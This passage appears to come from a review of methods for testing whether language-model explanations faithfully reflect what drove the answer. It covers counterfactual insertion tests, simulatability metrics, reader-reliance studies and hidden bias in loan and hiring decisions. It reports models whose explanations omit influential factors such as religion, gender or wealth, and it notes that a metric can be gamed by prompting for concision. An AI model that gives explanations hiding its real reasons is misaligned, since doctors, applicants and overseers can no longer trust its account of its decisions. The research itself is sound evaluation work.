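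### Direction, size and untested factors

Suppose the explanation of the woman's estimate said that being bedbound would help her recover. The CCT would stay at 0.33 because the explanation still mentions "bedbound", even though it presents the strongest reason for concern as a good sign. Even "the fact that she is bedbound is irrelevant" would count as a mention. The small models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested often made such errors, so this problem affects risk estimates in practice.

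A tester could extend the CCT to catch them by scoring each explanation +1 if it describes the word as raising the risk, −1 if it describes the word as lowering it and 0 if it doesn't mention the word, then correlating these values with the signed change in the estimate. In the example, every estimate rose or stayed the same. If the explanations described both "bedbound" and "anxious" as raising the risk, the score would still be 0.33. If they described "bedbound" as lowering it, the score would be −0.72.

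The CCT also ignores how much weight an explanation gives each factor. The model would get the same score whether it called anxiety the main danger and being bedbound a minor concern, or the reverse. Siegel and colleagues' general formula allows a graded measure of mention, but in their experiments they scored mention only as yes or no. A graded measure for risk estimates would require explanations with checkable phrases, such as "mainly because she is bedbound", and a rule for turning those phrases into numbers.

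Inserting words into the note also can't test whether the model would mention the nursing home, because it was already there. To test that, the tester has to think of the nursing home and edit it out. Later tests change whole concepts in this way, or measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers.

Some influences are hard to find even with the right word. If a note already contains one sufficient reason for a very high risk estimate, a second, equally strong reason will barely raise the estimate because it is already near the maximum. The 2025 paper notes that the test would then record the second reason as unimportant and mark down an explanation that named it.

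Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs out of the reasons in the explanations and checked whether the model gave the same answers. On a task where the model had to pick the sentence that violates common sense, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. For the woman, a tester could give the model only the sentence about her heart failure and her recovery from pneumonia. If the model returned 0.05, that would suggest something else in the note had raised the estimate to 0.12. But the model learned from full notes, so it might give an odd estimate just because the input was a single sentence without even the patient's age.

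All these tests examine explanations of edited inputs. A high CCT is evidence that a model tends to mention the influential words when it explains its estimates for a certain kind of note, but it doesn't guarantee that the one sentence the woman's doctor is reading mentions them.

### Odd insertions and missed paraphrases

The result depends on which words the tester inserts and how many. Atanasova and colleagues inserted either random adjectives and adverbs from a dictionary or words proposed by a model trained to find insertions that would change the answer. Each source supplied up to 16 insertions per input. The table gives the results on sentence pairs for a version of T5, a small Google model, that they fine-tuned to produce both answers and explanations.

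| Source of words | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Inputs where such an insertion went unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39% | 23% |
| Trained model | 57% | 26% |
| Both together | 65% | 35% |

The values in the last column rise with search effort, so the researchers warn against reading them as the overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

Randomly inserted words often make no sense in context. One insertion produced a "semi-formal drummer", and another, from Siegel and colleagues, a "takeout person". An estimate might change because the text has become strange, and a sensible explanation might leave out a word that has no clear meaning. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the insertions were and kept the top 20%. In 2025, they found that many of these were still highly unnatural and kept only the top 5%. For discharge notes, having doctors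 write the insertions would be better, though they might choose only words they expect to matter.

The tests can also misjudge whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. They look for the word itself or another form of it, such as "permanent" for "permanently". If the woman's explanation said "she will not be going back to her flat", a reader would understand that her move is permanent, but the program would record no mention. Counting this paraphrase would raise the CCT in the example from 0.33 to 0.66. The program in the 2025 study can also make the opposite error, because it accepts any explanation that contains the inserted word's letters in sequence. It would find "ill" in "will", for example.

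Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 of their models' explanations by hand and found no paraphrases of inserted words. Their models were small and had learned to imitate short human explanations, so this is weak evidence about current chatbots, which have a much wider vocabulary. To catch paraphrases, Siegel and colleagues tried in 2025 to have a language model decide whether an explanation refers to the insertion, but their early results suggested that this would introduce new errors.

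### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness, because they compare inputs with outputs without examining the reasoning in between. They can show at most that a model is self-consistent, meaning that its answers and explanations fit together. One part of a model could produce the estimate and another the explanation, and the two could still agree on every input tested. A deceptive model might also keep its answers and explanations consistent. A good result is also provisional, because the tester may not have found the edit that would expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank compare such testing to a long police interrogation, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector.

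They support the argument by running eight existing tests on the same 11 models. On sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B passed in 1% to 65% of cases, depending on the test. Some disagreement is expected because several of the tests examine reasoning written before the answer, while the counterfactual test examines explanations written after it. The researchers also used only 100 examples per task, and random sampling made scores on the existing tests vary considerably from run to run. So the disagreement is good evidence that none of these scores measures faithfulness in general, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual test fails to measure the influence of the words it inserts. Sun likewise argues that no single metric is enough for every task.

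Siegel and colleagues reply that inserting a word does reveal something about the reasoning process. If the output changes, the process depends on that word in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects this. Looking inside a model also doesn't guarantee a better answer. They cite a method that used internal states to detect when a model gives an answer it internally represents as untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features. Madsen and colleagues also accept self-consistency checks as a way to measure faithfulness to a model's behaviour.

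The woman's doctor only needs to know how the inputs observably affect the estimate. Knowing which parameters gave the nursing home its weight wouldn't change how much the doctor trusts the estimate. The objection is stronger when the tested inputs don't represent the rest well. According to the 2025 paper, on common-sense tasks the reasons that sound right to people are probably also the ones that influence an accurate model's answers. A model could then score well by writing what a person would say, even if its explanation didn't draw on how it reached its own answer. "Bedbound" allows this, since any doctor would name it as a reason. Words that change the estimate for no reason a doctor would think of make a harder test.

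Siegel and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba. A text described an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and the model had to say whether the man was outdoors. It gave "can't tell" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was added before "building", it gave "yes" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning "greyish".

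The explanation could still be partly right. The word "greyish" may have led the model to give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation correctly gives the model's new reason but omits what caused the change. Atanasova and colleagues recognise this possibility but assume, without testing it, that such cases are rare. They hold that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway. This seems right from the user's side, because someone who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the same answer without "greyish".

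Parcalabescu and Frank offer a measure, CC-SHAP, that needs no insertions. It uses SHAP values to estimate how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "nursing home" contributed most to the woman's estimate but "heart failure" contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low, even if no tester had thought of the nursing home. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency. It also doesn't check the explanation's content. The words "nursing home" could lead the model to write that the woman's breathing is stable, and the score could then be high even though the doctor would not learn that the nursing home mattered.

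## How length trades against information

A discharge note contains hundreds of facts, and a one-sentence explanation has room for two or three, so it has to omit some that affected the model's estimate. A five-sentence explanation could include more of these, but it would probably also include facts that had no effect, and the doctor couldn't tell which were which.

Siegel and colleagues (2025) treat each mention of an inserted word as a prediction that inserting it changed the model's decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise says that an explanation should ideally mention an insertion if and only if the insertion influences the decision.

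Two rates show how close a model comes to this ideal. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of decision-changing insertions that the explanations mention. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of idle insertions, those that left the decision unchanged, that the explanations mention anyway. With M for mention and D for a changed decision, as before:

$$\text{TPR} = P(M = 1 \mid D = 1), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(M = 1 \mid D = 0)$$

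At the ward's threshold of 0.20, two of the six words inserted into the old woman's note changed the decision. The explanations mentioned one of these two, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.5. Of the four words that didn't change the decision, the explanations mentioned only "anxious", so the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.25. Longer explanations might also have mentioned the other decision-changing word, "permanently", but they might have added "widowed" and "recurrent" too, which didn't change the decision.

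The original counterfactual test reports only the TPR, so repeating the whole input earns a perfect score.

### The same model, three scores

The phi-CCT, the correlation between mention and changed decisions, depends on both rates and on a quantity that has nothing to do with how the model writes. Let k be the number of decision-changing insertions divided by the number of idle ones. Then

$$\phi\text{-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,\big(k(1 - \text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR}\big)}}$$

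A hypothetical model can write in a concise style, with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.05, or in a full style, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. The table gives its phi-CCT for three sets of insertions.

| Insertions that change the decision | k | Concise style | Full style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The model writes the same way in every row, yet the full style does better than the concise style in the first, equally well in the second and much worse in the third. The difference depends on how many insertions change the decision. If 14 of 1,000 do, the concise style mentions 7 of those and about 49 that don't, while the full style mentions 11 and about 296. Switching to the full style adds 4 relevant mentions and almost 250 irrelevant ones. If 500 of the 1,000 change the decision, it adds 150 relevant mentions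 and only 125 irrelevant ones.

The lowest share in the table comes from a real test. Siegel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B which of two sentences violates common sense, and only 1.4% of the insertions changed its answer. They inserted random words, most of which make little difference. If a hospital's doctors chose the insertions, a larger share would probably change a risk model's decision. The same risk model would then get a different phi-CCT, and a different explanation length might look best. A phi-CCT therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many insertions changed the decision. The CCT, which uses graded impact, has much the same problem.

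If a score counts failures as a share of all changes to the input, a model can score well when few changes flip its prediction, even if its explanations mention none of them. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read images as well as text, uses a score that falls only when a change flips the prediction and the explanation omits that change. If 1.4% of changes flip the prediction, a model that mentions none of them still scores 0.986 out of 1. The paper warns that the score can saturate in this way, and also reports the TPR, which is the mention rate among flipped predictions alone.

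### One measure for several lengths

Siegel and colleagues introduced the F-AUROC to compare models without favouring one explanation length. The tester asks a model for explanations of several lengths and plots each length as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The tester then adds points for two trivial strategies, (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for mentioning everything, and joins the outermost points with straight lines. The F-AUROC is the area under those lines.

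The straight lines are valid because a user can reach any point on them by mixing styles. For example, choosing between the concise and full styles by coin toss for each patient would give a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.175, halfway between the rates for the two styles.

For the imaginary model, the boundary runs from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8) to (1, 1). The area has three parts, each a width times an average height:

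$$0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.65 + 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.805$$

A model whose mentions have no connection with impact would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The share of insertions that change the decision doesn't enter the calculation, so the result is 0.805 for every row of the table. That share does affect how precisely one can measure the TPR. If it is 1.4%, a test with 20,000 insertions has only about 280 that change the decision.

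The model's F-AUROC would be 0.725 if it ignored length instructions and always wrote concisely, and 0.75 if it always wrote in full. A model therefore scores higher for being able to write at different lengths, which doesn't help a hospital that will only ever display one sentence. Such a hospital should compare the candidate models' two rates at one sentence, because the model with the higher F-AUROC could be worse at that length.

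Like the phi-CCT, the F-AUROC works only if some decisions change, so for rare outcomes the tester has to use a threshold such as the ward's 0.20.

### What length, size and chat training changed

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models. Sixty-eight were openly available models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. They came in 34 pairs, with one version trained only on raw text and the other trained further to follow instructions. The remaining seven were commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The tasks were the sentence pairs, five-option multiple-choice questions about common sense, and the choice between a sensible and a nonsensical sentence. Prompts for the instruction-trained models asked for a "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanation, or left the length open.

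Qwen2.5-72B got higher CCT and phi-CCT scores when the prompt asked for concise explanations. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of insertions that matter, as in the last row of the table, rather than to greater faithfulness. The effect was largest on the task where only 1.4% of insertions mattered. A developer could therefore raise a model's phi-CCT by adding "be concise" to the prompt, without making the model any better at distinguishing words that influence its answer from words that don't.

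Within each model family, larger models did better on F-AUROC. The larger versions of Qwen2.5 mentioned more of the influential words at the same rate of false mentions. Every measure of faithfulness in the study also rose with the model's accuracy on the task.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the same trend for another kind of explanation. A model explains its classification of a text by editing the text so that its own prediction should change, and the explanation counts as faithful if the prediction does change. The share of successful edits was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. This wasn't mainly because larger models made longer edits, which helps rule out length as the cause of the trend.

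Size may matter less among models that are already capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour, and found mixed trends. It suggests that weak models give poor explanations, but that the link between size and quality no longer holds above a modest level of ability. This need not contradict the other results, because helping someone predict behaviour differs from mentioning an inserted word. But a hospital choosing between two large current models can't assume that the larger one explains itself better. The 75 models also date from early 2025 or before, and they answered common-sense questions that didn't involve sifting through a long record.

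Training a model to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates. Judged by phi-CCT alone, the instruction-trained models looked more faithful than the raw-text models on the multiple-choice questions but less faithful on the sentence pairs.

The two rates suggest that most of the difference in phi-CCT may come from the two kinds of model being at different points on the same curve of TPR against FPR. The raw-text models imitated the human explanations in their prompts, including their length. On the sentence pairs, these were shorter than what instruction-trained models write by default, and imitating them lowered both the TPR and the FPR. On the multiple-choice questions they were longer, and both rates rose. In each case, the kind of model that wrote shorter explanations got the higher phi-CCT.

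A developer could make this mistake with a risk model. If CLSGen's phi-CCT rose after fine-tuning on one-sentence explanations, the developer would need both rates to know whether the explanations contained better-chosen information or just less of it.

### Text that reveals the estimate and adds no reason

All these measures depend on which words an explanation contains. They are of little use for text such as "The risk is high", which reveals the estimate without giving a reason. A longer version, "Taking the whole clinical picture into account, this patient faces an elevated probability of death in the coming weeks", has 19 words and still gives no reason.

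In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure what an explanation contributes beyond the answer. They used a small language model as an observer, standing in for a person, to predict the tested model's output once from the input alone and once from the input and the explanation. If the explanation helps, the observer should be right more often with it.

An observer could also be right because the explanation gives the answer away. Hase and colleagues say that an explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from the explanation without seeing the input. They sort the cases into a leaking and a non-leaking group, calculate the gain in each, and average the two gains. Let A stand for 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from what is in the brackets, and 0 otherwise, with x for the input and e for the explanation. With n₁ leaking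 cases and n₀ others,

$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in \text{group } g}\big(A_i(x, e) - A_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

In an invented test with 100 discharge notes, an observer predicts whether a model rated each patient as high or low risk. In the 80 cases where the explanation leaks the model's rating, it raises the observer's correct predictions from 56 to 80, a gain of 0.30 in accuracy. In the other 20 cases, correct predictions rise from 12 to 13, a gain of 0.05. The LAS is the average of these two gains, 0.175, whereas the plain gain over all 100 notes is 0.25. Weighting the two groups equally keeps the leaking cases from dominating just because there are more of them.

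A good reason often makes the conclusion obvious, so leaking isn't a fault in itself, and Hase and colleagues don't treat it as one. For example, "She has stopped eating and her heart failure no longer responds to treatment" leaks a high risk because it describes someone who is dying. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in one dataset of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for sentence pairs. CLSGen's explanations nearly always leak in this sense, since another language model could infer the written verdict from them.

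However, the adjustment can still reward an explanation that only states the answer. "The risk is high" belongs in the leaking group, where it helps the observer as much as a real reason would, because the observer only has to repeat it. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) showed that vacuous sentences that merely join a question to its answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator," received high LAS scores.

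Chen and colleagues proposed to use such a sentence as the starting point and to measure what the explanation adds to it. They train two evaluator models to predict the answer. One, g′, reads only the vacuous sentence b. The other, g, reads b together with the explanation r. For an answer y,

$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

If g′ gives the answer "high risk" a probability of 0.80, and g gives it 0.95 when the explanation is included, the REV is ln(0.95 / 0.80), or 0.17. An explanation that only repeats b leaves the probability at 0.80 and scores 0. One that suggests a low risk might reduce it to 0.60 and score −0.29. On a set of common-sense questions, Chen and colleagues found that human explanations scored highest on both REV and LAS, but only REV gave the vacuous sentences a low score.

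An awkward feature of REV is that it relies on evaluators that don't fully use their input. The vacuous sentence already contains the answer, so an evaluator that uses it well should be nearly certain. If g′ gave the answer a probability of 1, no explanation, however good, could score above 0.

REV's baseline also combines the answer with the input, so REV measures information that the input lacks, such as background knowledge. That suits a short question about mushrooms. But a discharge note already contains the facts a doctor needs, spread over several pages, and a useful explanation picks out the two that moved the estimate. For a doctor who has only glanced at the note, a fairer baseline would be the number 0.12 and whatever the doctor already knows about the patient.

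Neither LAS nor REV fully tests faithfulness. LAS comes closer, because the observer has to predict what the model did. REV can be positive for a wrong answer if the explanation supports it well, and its evaluators are trained on human explanations, so it may favour reasons that people find natural. Both would need changes to work with probabilities. For instance, one could record how far the observer's guess is from the model's 0.12 before and after reading the explanation. If the reader can see the estimate anyway, it would be better to have the observer predict the model's estimate for an edited note, because the original number wouldn't reveal the answer.

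*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) added explanations to the worked examples that a model sees before it answers new questions. It found no clear relationship between an explanation's length and how much it helped. Explanations the model had written itself were often longer, but they generally helped no more than those written by people or other models. The explanations also differed in authorship and style, so the paper calls for more controlled experiments.

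### What longer explanations do to readers

Readers respond to the length of an explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 members of the public. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, but not the model's own confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

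One experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, had only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation.

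The hundred-word explanations made participants more confident than the nine-word ones did, but no better at spotting mistakes. The AUROC, here the chance that a participant gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the short ones. A statistical comparison gave moderate evidence that the two didn't differ.

The wording used to express uncertainty also had a strong effect. "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence and "I am sure" raised it. This wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, which probably lowered the AUROC at every length. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants more than a longer explanation did. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two happened to match, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from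 wrong ones.

Participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled the model, their own answers were right only 33% of the time. A doctor can compare an explanation with the note, so more detail might help. A doctor would also see the estimate itself, which the participants did not see, and this might weaken the effect of length.

Merely including an explanation can also mislead people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made participants more likely to adopt a model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also became more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, they answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave none. One participant complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete",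 so readers may ask for more text even if it harms their judgement.

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students, who judged chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 80 images in four sets of 20. For one set, the system gave only its suggested finding, such as pneumonia. For the others, it added a written explanation, a saliency map (a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the system's suggestion), or both.

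Participants liked the written explanations best. They judged the system with maps alone to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although their advice was equally accurate. But when the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were less accurate than those with a map (by 6.2 points) or with text and a map (by 7.3 points).

The worst cases were those where the suggested finding was wrong but much of the explanation was factually correct. In those cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to accept the wrong finding with a text explanation alone than with no explanation. The woman's doctor is in a similar position when checking a true sentence about her heart failure.

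Kayser (2025), in *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, summarizes the study as showing that reliance on text led to more diagnostic errors. This holds for the cases with wrong advice. Across all the images, the four conditions did not differ significantly, because readers who agree with the system more often also benefit when it is right. The harm from a persuasive text therefore depends on how often the estimate behind it is wrong.

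Kayser and colleagues did not vary the length of the text, so their study doesn't show whether a shorter explanation would have done less damage. Participants took almost a fifth longer per image with a text explanation (42.8 seconds) than without an explanation (36.0 seconds).

### What a length limit should depend on

The two rates can be turned into a rule for choosing a length. Let π be the share of the facts in a note that moved the estimate. Let V be the value to the reader of hearing about one of these, and C the cost of hearing about an idle one, which includes reading time and misplaced trust. The imaginary model's full style is then better than its concise one if

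$$\pi\,(0.8 - 0.5)\,V > (1 - \pi)\,(0.3 - 0.05)\,C$$

If half the facts matter, the full style is better once V reaches 0.83 times C, but if only 1.4% matter, V has to be about 59 times C. A length limit should therefore be based on the model's measured rates at each length, because extra words have only drawbacks once longer explanations stop including more of the facts that matter.

V and C also depend on the reader. The woman's doctor can find out in a minute whether the nursing home is temporary, and the answer may decide whether a specialist visits her, so V is high and a false lead does little harm. Her family can't check which facts the model used, and an irrelevant detail such as "widowed" could upset them for no reason, so they need a shorter explanation than the doctor does. A person reviewing a blocked chatbot request may need only the word that triggered the block.

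A fixed number of sentences doesn't account for differences between patients. If the nursing home and the woman's age explain nearly all of the difference between an average risk of 0.04 and her 0.12, one sentence can name both. If eight facts each added 0.01, a sentence that named two of them would cover a quarter of the difference and make those two look decisive. It would be more accurate to write that many small factors raised her risk and none stood out, which also fits in one sentence.

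## What the tests find in general-purpose models

A hospital, bank or employer can prompt a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, instead of training its own, and read the explanation that comes with the answer. Researchers have tested such explanations on decisions about health, loans and jobs. Most of these decisions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the results apply most directly to risk estimates that someone compares with a threshold.

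### Influential facts that go unmentioned

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues changed whole concepts instead of inserting single words. A concept is a piece of information in the question, such as a patient's vital signs, so this test could cover the nursing home in the old woman's note. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, then rewrote the question with one of them removed or changed. The tested model answered each version 50 times and explained each answer.

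The causal effect of a concept C is the average shift in the model's answers over K edits of that concept:

$$\text{CE}(C) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_y P_k(y)\,\ln\frac{P_k(y)}{P_0(y)}$$

P₀(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P_k(y) is its probability after edit k. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. As with the CCT, the faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured and explanation-implied effects, here across all the concepts in a question.

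Unlike the CCT, this formula gives extra weight to changes in low risks. If removing the nursing home lowered the woman's risk from 0.12 to 0.05, its causal effect would be 0.029. An equal fall from 0.50 to 0.43 would give an effect of 0.010.

The medical test used 30 questions from licensing exams, each describing a patient. The researchers removed concepts but did not alter them, because a small change to a clinical value may or may not matter medically. They also tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. The table gives the average faithfulness scores with 90% intervals.

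| Model | Medical questions | Social-bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by score, so GPT-3.5's apparent lead is weak evidence against the 75-model study, in which larger models did better. All three models are also old. The individual cases are more informative than the averages.

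One medical question asks the model to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed during cheerleading practice. She is alert when she reaches hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which, like the old woman's heart failure, were true facts but had smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

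### Hidden reasons in hiring and lending

Matton and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with different strengths, was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

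Explanations can also omit the effect of safety training. In one of the social-bias questions, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always replied that the situation was too ambiguous to tell. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, though the situation was no clearer. The mention of wealth had apparently made the model cautious, and its explanations left this out.

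GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern and also a social bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, so that the man asking for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose him. Its explanations almost never cited wealth. It still scored 0.72 for faithfulness on this question, compared with −0.34 for GPT-4o, because GPT-3.5's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which did influence its answers. A model can therefore score well on faithfulness even when its explanations leave out a bias. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not raise their scores.

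A tester who suspects gender bias can change the applicant's gender, but other influences are harder to guess. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for them. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and lists attributes that might matter. For each attribute, it writes instructions for making two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that plays it down or removes it. The tested model then reasons about each version and accepts or rejects it.

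If an attribute doesn't matter, about as many decisions should flip in one direction as in the other. The researchers report an attribute as a hidden bias if significantly more decisions flip one way than the other and the model cites the attribute as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs that flipped. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives some of the largest effects on hiring and loans.

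| Decision | Model | Attribute | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | +3.7 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | +4.8 |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female applicant | +5.1 |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Black applicant | +5.1 |
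| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Better Spanish | +4.0 |

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version with the explanation that the applicant's debts were too high, and approved the other with the explanation that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across all the pairs in which religion changed the decision, 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion.

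All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and warn that other features of the applications may partly explain the direction of these effects. Some of the effects are also uncertain, because although all of them passed the significance test, only 67% had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

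The search itself seems to work. To test this, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes, and either to hide or state that it was doing so. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly left out all 40 stated ones.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and gender much more often than the other models, so few of its biases counted as hidden. But this method, like the CCT, counts a fact as mentioned even when the model writes that it didn't matter. In loan decisions, Grok wrote that such facts were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which could keep a bias from being counted as hidden even if those facts had changed the decision.

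These results concern reasoning written before the decision. A short explanation has even less room to mention religion.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that omits some influences may still tell the reader a lot about how the model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests this by having observers predict the model's answers. The model first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The observer then sees a second patient, whose record differs from the first patient's in at most two facts. It predicts the model's answer for this patient twice, once with only the model's first answer and once with the explanation as well.

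The second patient comes from the same dataset as the first, so the combination of facts is one that really occurs. The test used 7,000 such pairs on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff departures, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models served as observers. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

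This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. A score of 1 means observers who saw the explanations predicted every answer correctly, and a negative score means the explanations made their predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive average, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows six of them. Its last column gives the rate of "highly misleading unfaithfulness", the study's term for cases where all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

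| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

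In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation when it had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve, which went against that principle.

The last column probably overstates the harm, because it doesn't require that any observer was right before reading the explanation. Some of the second cases may just have been hard to predict. A fair explanation can also look wrong if the model sometimes answers the same question differently.

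The gains may also look better than they should because, without an explanation, the observers predicted too many changed answers. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and the explanation reduced this to 18%. Any firm argument for the first answer might have had some of this effect, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons. The two strongest observers made fewer such mistakes without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

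The researchers tested whether it matters which model writes the explanation by replacing each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged self-knowledge (information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks), its own explanation should help more than the replacement.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
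|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, a model's own explanation helped more than another model's, which is good evidence for some self-knowledge. But the other model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% of the gain. So most of what an observer learns from an explanation could have come from another capable model that saw only the question and the answer. The other model's explanations might still be correct, since models that give the same answer may weigh the facts in similar ways. They might also help because they describe how a sensible person would decide, and the models usually decide that way too.

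The Qwen 3 models produced both a long reasoning text (722 words on average) and an explanation for the user (135 words), and the explanation helped observers more. This is encouraging for short explanations, but 135 words is still several times the length of the sentence about the old woman, and the study didn't test explanations that short.

### How explanations can help and still omit a bias

Explanations can produce a positive gain overall and still hide a bias. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 pairs of similar loan applicants. An observer predicts 700 of the model's decisions correctly without explanations and 800 with them, so the NSG is 100/300, or 33.3%. In 100 of the pairs, the applicants differ in religion, which changes four decisions. The explanations never mention religion, and the observer gets all four wrong.

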